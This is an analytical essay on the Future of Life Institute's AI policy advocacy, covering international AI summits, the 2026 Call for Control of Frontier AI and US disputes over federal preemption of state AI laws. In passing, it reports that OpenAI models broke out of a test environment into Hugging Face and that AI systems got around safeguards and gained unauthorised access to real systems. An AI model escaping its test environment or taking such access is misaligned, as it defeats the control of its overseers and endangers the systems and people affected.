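The United States had no federal law on these models to delay. Congress had not passed one in 2023, when extinction was in the headlines, so the later change of emphasis can hardly explain why there was still none by May 2024. Brakel worried that voluntary commitments would give governments an excuse to wait, and they may have. But the Seoul commitments were about severe risks, so if they delayed legislation, it was not by drawing attention away from those risks.

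Tegmark gave a better explanation in his interview with Albergotti. He said lobbyists used competition with China to derail regulation, although China had cracked down on its own technology companies more than America had. That argument can delay a law about either extinction or biased hiring tools.

### The opposite charge

Other critics think talk of extinction is the distraction. The journalist Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, also begins with tobacco but draws the opposite lesson. Cigarette makers responded to the evidence on smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that the AI industry does something "radically different" and "floods the zone with potential future risks". On this view, politicians who are busy with a future superintelligence have less time for what AI products do to people today. Peta Masters,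 a computer scientist quoted in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), similarly worried that leading developers benefit from mystifying non-specialists and making exaggerated claims.

Some critics also suspect that large companies invite strict rules because only they can afford to comply. FLI's proposals are open to this objection, since licences for large training runs would burden a start-up more than they would burden Google, and limits on open-source release would hurt companies whose business is giving models away. FLI can answer that very few start-ups own the several thousand cutting-edge chips that a large training run needs.

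The evidence for a plot is weak here too. Google, Microsoft and Meta spent 2022 and 2023 trying to narrow the AI Act, which is not what companies do if they want heavy regulation to keep out rivals. Yet a company can warn about distant dangers in public while resisting specific duties in private. That behaviour would give both sides grounds for complaint, and it fits the facts better than either charge alone, at least for OpenAI and Google.

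Tegmark replies that governments need to address present harms and future risks together, and can. FLI's record suggests he is sincere. Its proposed programme for Bletchley opened with a session on existing harms, with speakers on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, both of which involved simple algorithms. He is right about legislation, since the AI Act covers both hiring tools and systemic risk, but his argument is weaker for a two-day summit. FLI itself asked Britain to leave autonomous weapons off the agenda because including too many issues "could undermine progress". Someone who thinks surveillance or discrimination is more urgent could use the same argument to leave extinction off the agenda.

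### From Paris to the United Nations

The shift that Tegmark described in Seoul is much easier to see in Paris, nine months later. *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2024) set out FLI's separate requests for France, China, the United States and the EU AI Office. But policymakers at the February 2025 summit moved away from existential risk, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Vance was open about his government's economic aims, so the shift can be explained without a hidden campaign.

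India held the fourth meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Of the four summits, only Bletchley had "safety" in its name.

Existential risk came back in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories cited AI systems that had got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They asked for:

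- safety protocols from companies, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation
- common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents
- work towards an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach dangerous levels of capability.

FLI's Bletchley proposals had included both independent testing and a global agency three years earlier. The leaders may not have taken these ideas from FLI, since many others had proposed them too. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the measures as binding, but the text is weaker. In it, the leaders ask companies to write the protocols and ask UN members only to "explore creating" the institution.

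Twenty-two people from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at first. The list did not include the United States, China or the four summit hosts (Britain, South Korea, France and India). The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The day after that, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and called for international cooperation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

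FLI welcomed the leaders' statements but wanted much more. Aguirre (2026), who by then held Tegmark's former title of president, gave its response to the week's events in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. He asked every country to require licenses before development and again before release, establish criminal liability for executives, and bar unsafe companies from its market. He also demanded a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems more capable. This demand is narrower than the pause letter's in that it covers one capability instead of every model above a certain size, but it has no six-month limit.

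In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, a direct reply to the Call, Brakel (2026) claimed that heads of state had recognised "for the first time" that companies cannot manage AI's risks alone. That is an exaggeration, because the EU had already enacted a law on the subject. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed on-site safety inspectors, and Brakel insisted that governments must not build a "liability shield" for the companies in return. So FLI now shares some of its critics' suspicion of companies that ask for regulation.

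In November, France, five of the governments behind the Call and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed a follow-up. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and named loss of control among the risks. Google and Meta were not among the first signatories, and FLI was not among the four civil society organisations that signed.

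### Tegmark's forecast of November 2024

At a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024, Tegmark predicted that the United States and China would end the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI smarter than people at virtually all tasks. Each would "just put in national safety standards, just like they did for medicines and airplanes", according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*. He expected them to act separately, because neither government would let a company build something that could take away its power. They would then worry about North Korea and others, and push the rest of the world into a treaty banning AGI until someone had worked out how to control it. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) presents the standards as a proposal, but Tegmark's quoted words, "I think what will happen is", introduce a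 prediction.

Tegmark's forecast had not come true by December 2026, but he gave no date, so it still can. The American government had become more willing to intervene. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July it had spent two months restricting frontier models and selectively releasing them, and that export controls had made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks. This supports Tegmark's view that governments want to stay in control. But Fortune found few rules and little transparency in the process, whereas a drug company knows in advance what it has to prove. American safety laws for frontier models came from the states.

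China's rules for generative AI services can't count as a prediction fulfilled, because they existed before Tegmark spoke and FLI's Bletchley paper mentions them. There is no sign of the treaty, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) describes the two countries moving further apart. In his September statement, Brakel still treats an agreement between them as something for the future and asks governments to pay for the hardware that could verify it.

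## Opposing a federal ban on state AI laws, 2025–2026

FLI spent much of 2025 and 2026 defending US state laws that require far less than it wants, because the likely alternative was no rules.

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or set a single standard that states may not add to. It can also forbid state rules without replacing them with federal ones, which is roughly what the House of Representatives voted for in May 2025.

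States had become the main source of American AI rules because Congress had passed none for the most capable models. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that give federal lawmakers examples to build on.

### The state laws on frontier models

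California's legislature acted first, passing SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. FLI supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. France, Germany and Italy had made much the same argument in Brussels a year earlier.

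Three states have since enacted lighter laws:

- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns.
- New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident.
- Illinois's law also covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

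The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute is a free-market think tank and not a natural ally of FLI, which suggests that the laws are moderate. In California, a developer can release a model without anyone's approval. SB 53 also applies only above 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would count as a systemic risk in Europe but fall outside the Californian law.

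FLI's role in the state laws that passed is harder to establish than its support for the bill that failed. Three other groups (Encode, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project) sponsored SB 53. In New York, the legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act.

### How the ten-year ban failed

The moratorium began in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which approved it on 14 May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, with a few exceptions. The House passed the bill on 22 May by one vote.

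Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. Everything in such a bill has to concern federal money, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban to require states that wanted federal broadband grants to suspend their AI laws. He later tied the requirement to a new $500 million fund. Rich states could have declined the money and kept their laws, so this version would not have produced the uniform rules its supporters wanted.

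On 29 June Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who had opposed the ban. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. This condition could have cancelled the exemption, because a law like Tennessee's against AI imitations of musicians burdens AI on purpose. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying the provision could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

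The Senate removed the moratorium early on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. FLI often cites this result, but it overstates senators' opposition to the idea. Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed, when senators who liked the ban had little to gain by voting to keep it.

Opposition to the ban was broad. The Future of Life Institute's *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025) thanks 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general, more than 140 organisations, and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who wrote on behalf of most Republican governors. FLI also released a video advertisement against preemption. Jason Van Beek, its chief government affairs officer, told *The Washington Post* that under the ban a Washington nail salon would face more rules than AI companies. The comparison is inexact, because AI companies would still have had to obey federal law and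 the general state laws that bind every business. After the vote, Tegmark told *TIME* that the Senate had rejected a "Big Tech power grab".

FLI signed only one of the two large joint letters from civil society. It did not sign *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which Demand Progress and well over a hundred other groups sent to the House on 19 May. That letter deals mostly with discrimination, consumer protection and workers' rights, though it mentions biological weapons. FLI did sign a 30 June letter to the Senate's leaders, alongside Common Sense Media, Encode, more than 100 other organisations and Fiefia. FLI's newsletter quotes the June letter when it thanks the 140 organisations, which included FLI itself.

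The point about Tennessee's musicians appeared in the June letter on the same day Blackburn changed her mind. The letter may have helped persuade her, but the timing doesn't show whether it did, and FLI was one of many signatories. For its own work, FLI can point to an advertisement, some interviews and that signature. Republican governors and attorneys general probably had more influence on Republican senators.

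### The attempts that followed

By November 2025 Republican leaders were trying again to pass a federal ban on state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time they wanted to use the annual defence bill. They failed again, and FLI's Taylor Jones later wrote that they had tried to "sneak it into" the bill (Jones 2026, *Statement*).

In December President Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Jones called this one "fairly weak" without Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move on preemption since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).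 Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

On 20 March 2026, the White House published recommendations asking Congress for a law. Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, replied that any framework with preemption but "without meaningful guardrails isn't serious about protecting Americans". He also accused David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, of trying to block child safety legislation in Utah. The White House had called Fiefia's Utah AI safety bill unfixable. Fiefia withdrew the bill this year, but Keith reports that he will bring it back next session.

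All these attempts offered the states little or nothing in exchange for their powers. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more serious draft proposal. It would require large developers to keep the government informed about their frontier models and plan for the most severe risks (Novak, *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, 2026). Preemption would last three years and cover only state laws on the development of AI (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026).

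This limit would spare most state AI laws, since rules on how employers or schools use AI are not rules on developing it. But SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law are aimed at developers, so even the narrower form of preemption would threaten the laws closest to FLI's main concern. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

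Obernolte introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. The bill added independent audits, which FLI has wanted since 2023, and duties that increase with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

In the Senate, Cruz worked on another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the majority leader, John Thune. People who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* thought it was the only one with a chance before 2027. Negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block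 unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that a committee could now take up a bill only after the November election.

As of early December 2026, no federal law had displaced the states' AI laws. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and colleagues (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change of control, though they think a federal standard has become possible. FLI titled its statement on the Senate results "The pro-human movement is winning".

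### From lobbying officials to persuading voters

FLI had mostly written position papers for people who draft laws in Brussels, but in the United States it now also buys advertising. Hardin (2026) reports in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that FLI's Protect What's Human campaign, launched on 9 February 2026, could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine (2026) put the North Carolina share at $1.2 million, for television, streaming and online ads.

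The advertisements are about work and family. One praises the hands that built America and says a machine can't "teach a son right from wrong". The launch also featured Megan Garcia, who sued an AI chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. FLI's critics had long complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms like these, and FLI was now putting them first. It could do so without dropping its older demands, because voters who want safety rules for chatbots may well support rules for the models behind them.

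FLI looked for allies on both the left and the right. In March 2026 it announced a statement of shared principles from conservative, progressive and civil society groups. Five days later Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps, according to FLI. The partnership doesn't regulate any AI developer, but DeSantis is a useful partner against preemption because he is a prominent Republican who wants states to keep their powers.

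FLI's opponents have more money. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with over $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports national rules in place of state ones. Its first target was Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress.

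On these figures, the super PAC started with at least twelve times the maximum budget of FLI's campaign. Unlike the super PAC, FLI is a charity and may not support candidates. Still, $8 million is more than a third of FLI's 2024 revenue and many times what it declared for EU advocacy that year. Little of it would appear in federal lobbying disclosures, which cover contacts with lawmakers and officials but not advertisements to the public.

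### An "FDA for AI" and a ban on superintelligence

Tegmark has also continued to lobby senators directly. He gave them five recommendations in October 2023, in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023). On 16 September 2026 he was due back on Capitol Hill for a private briefing with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Curi (2026) first reported, in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, that Senator Bernie Sanders had called the meeting to discuss the "extraordinary dangers" of AI.

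No AI company was listed as a speaker. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) describes the three speakers as having no direct stake in the rules, but Tegmark co-founded an organisation that lobbies for those rules.

Afterwards, Tegmark said that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington and repeated his 2023 call for an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). That proposal would put the burden of proof on the company before it could sell a model. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer may release a model once it has described its precautions.

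The comparison with drugs faces the same objection that Microsoft raised to the EU's AI Act, because a general-purpose model, unlike a drug, has no single use to test. Approval before sale would also have come too late to stop the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test environment. FLI's newer demand for a licence before both development and release would address the timing problem, but regulators would still have no single use to test.

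In October 2025, FLI organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates.

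This changed what FLI asks of lawmakers. The 2023 pause letter asked for a halt of at least six months, and a licensing system lets a company proceed once it passes the tests. The superintelligence ban has no end date, and even a company with excellent test results would have to wait for scientists and the public to agree. The ban is also narrower than the 2023 pause because it doesn't cover other AI. No state's frontier AI law comes close to it. The most similar bill in Congress, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

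### Would one national rule be better?

There are good reasons to want a single American standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the panel on 1 December that state online safety laws already contradict each other. Some require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. States may also define AI products differently. Schruers argued that the costs fall hardest on small businesses and may drive some services out of a state. He said that "preemption for its own sake" is not the objective.

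The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who was disappointed that the moratorium failed, argues that when a technology is new and poorly understood, lobbyists are most likely to win rules that hurt competition and open-source developers. His argument applies to hasty federal rules as well as state ones.

National security is the federal government's job, and a model that helps someone make a biological weapon in Ohio endangers every other state. Even Fiefia accepts this, and he wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines while the states keep responsibility for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. That division would give the federal government most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover.

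Schruers' point about contradictory rules is strong for age checks but much weaker for the frontier laws. A developer that must report an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. These laws also apply only to large developers, which can afford the paperwork. The case for a national standard will still grow if more states pass their own laws, because a fourth or fifth could make the rules harder to reconcile.

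FLI replied that it rejects preemption "without meaningful guardrails", which leaves room for a deal. At the same panel, Alan Butler of EPIC described one in which Congress would match the strongest state protections and courts would settle direct conflicts between state and federal law in the ordinary way. The dispute would then be over how strong the guardrails must be and whether three years is acceptable. Fiefia thinks it isn't, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

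FLI's defence of state AI laws seems at odds with its record in Europe, where it supported one binding law for 27 countries. In 2023 it warned that separate national authorities might enforce the AI Act differently, which is close to Schruers' complaint about the states. The two positions would be inconsistent if FLI opposed preemption on the grounds that local governments should make their own rules.

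FLI's objection makes more sense as one about what the rules contain. The AI Act put duties on model developers where most member states had none, while the moratorium would have removed state duties without replacing them. On that view, FLI can support EU-wide rules and oppose a federal ban on state rules. It also implies that FLI should be willing to give up SB 53 for a clearly stronger federal law. The Senate draft, with its power to block unsafe models, might have been such a law. Phrases like "Big Tech power grab" were useful against the moratorium, but they will make it harder for FLI to explain to its new allies, especially those who care more about states' rights than about AI, why it might one day accept preemption.
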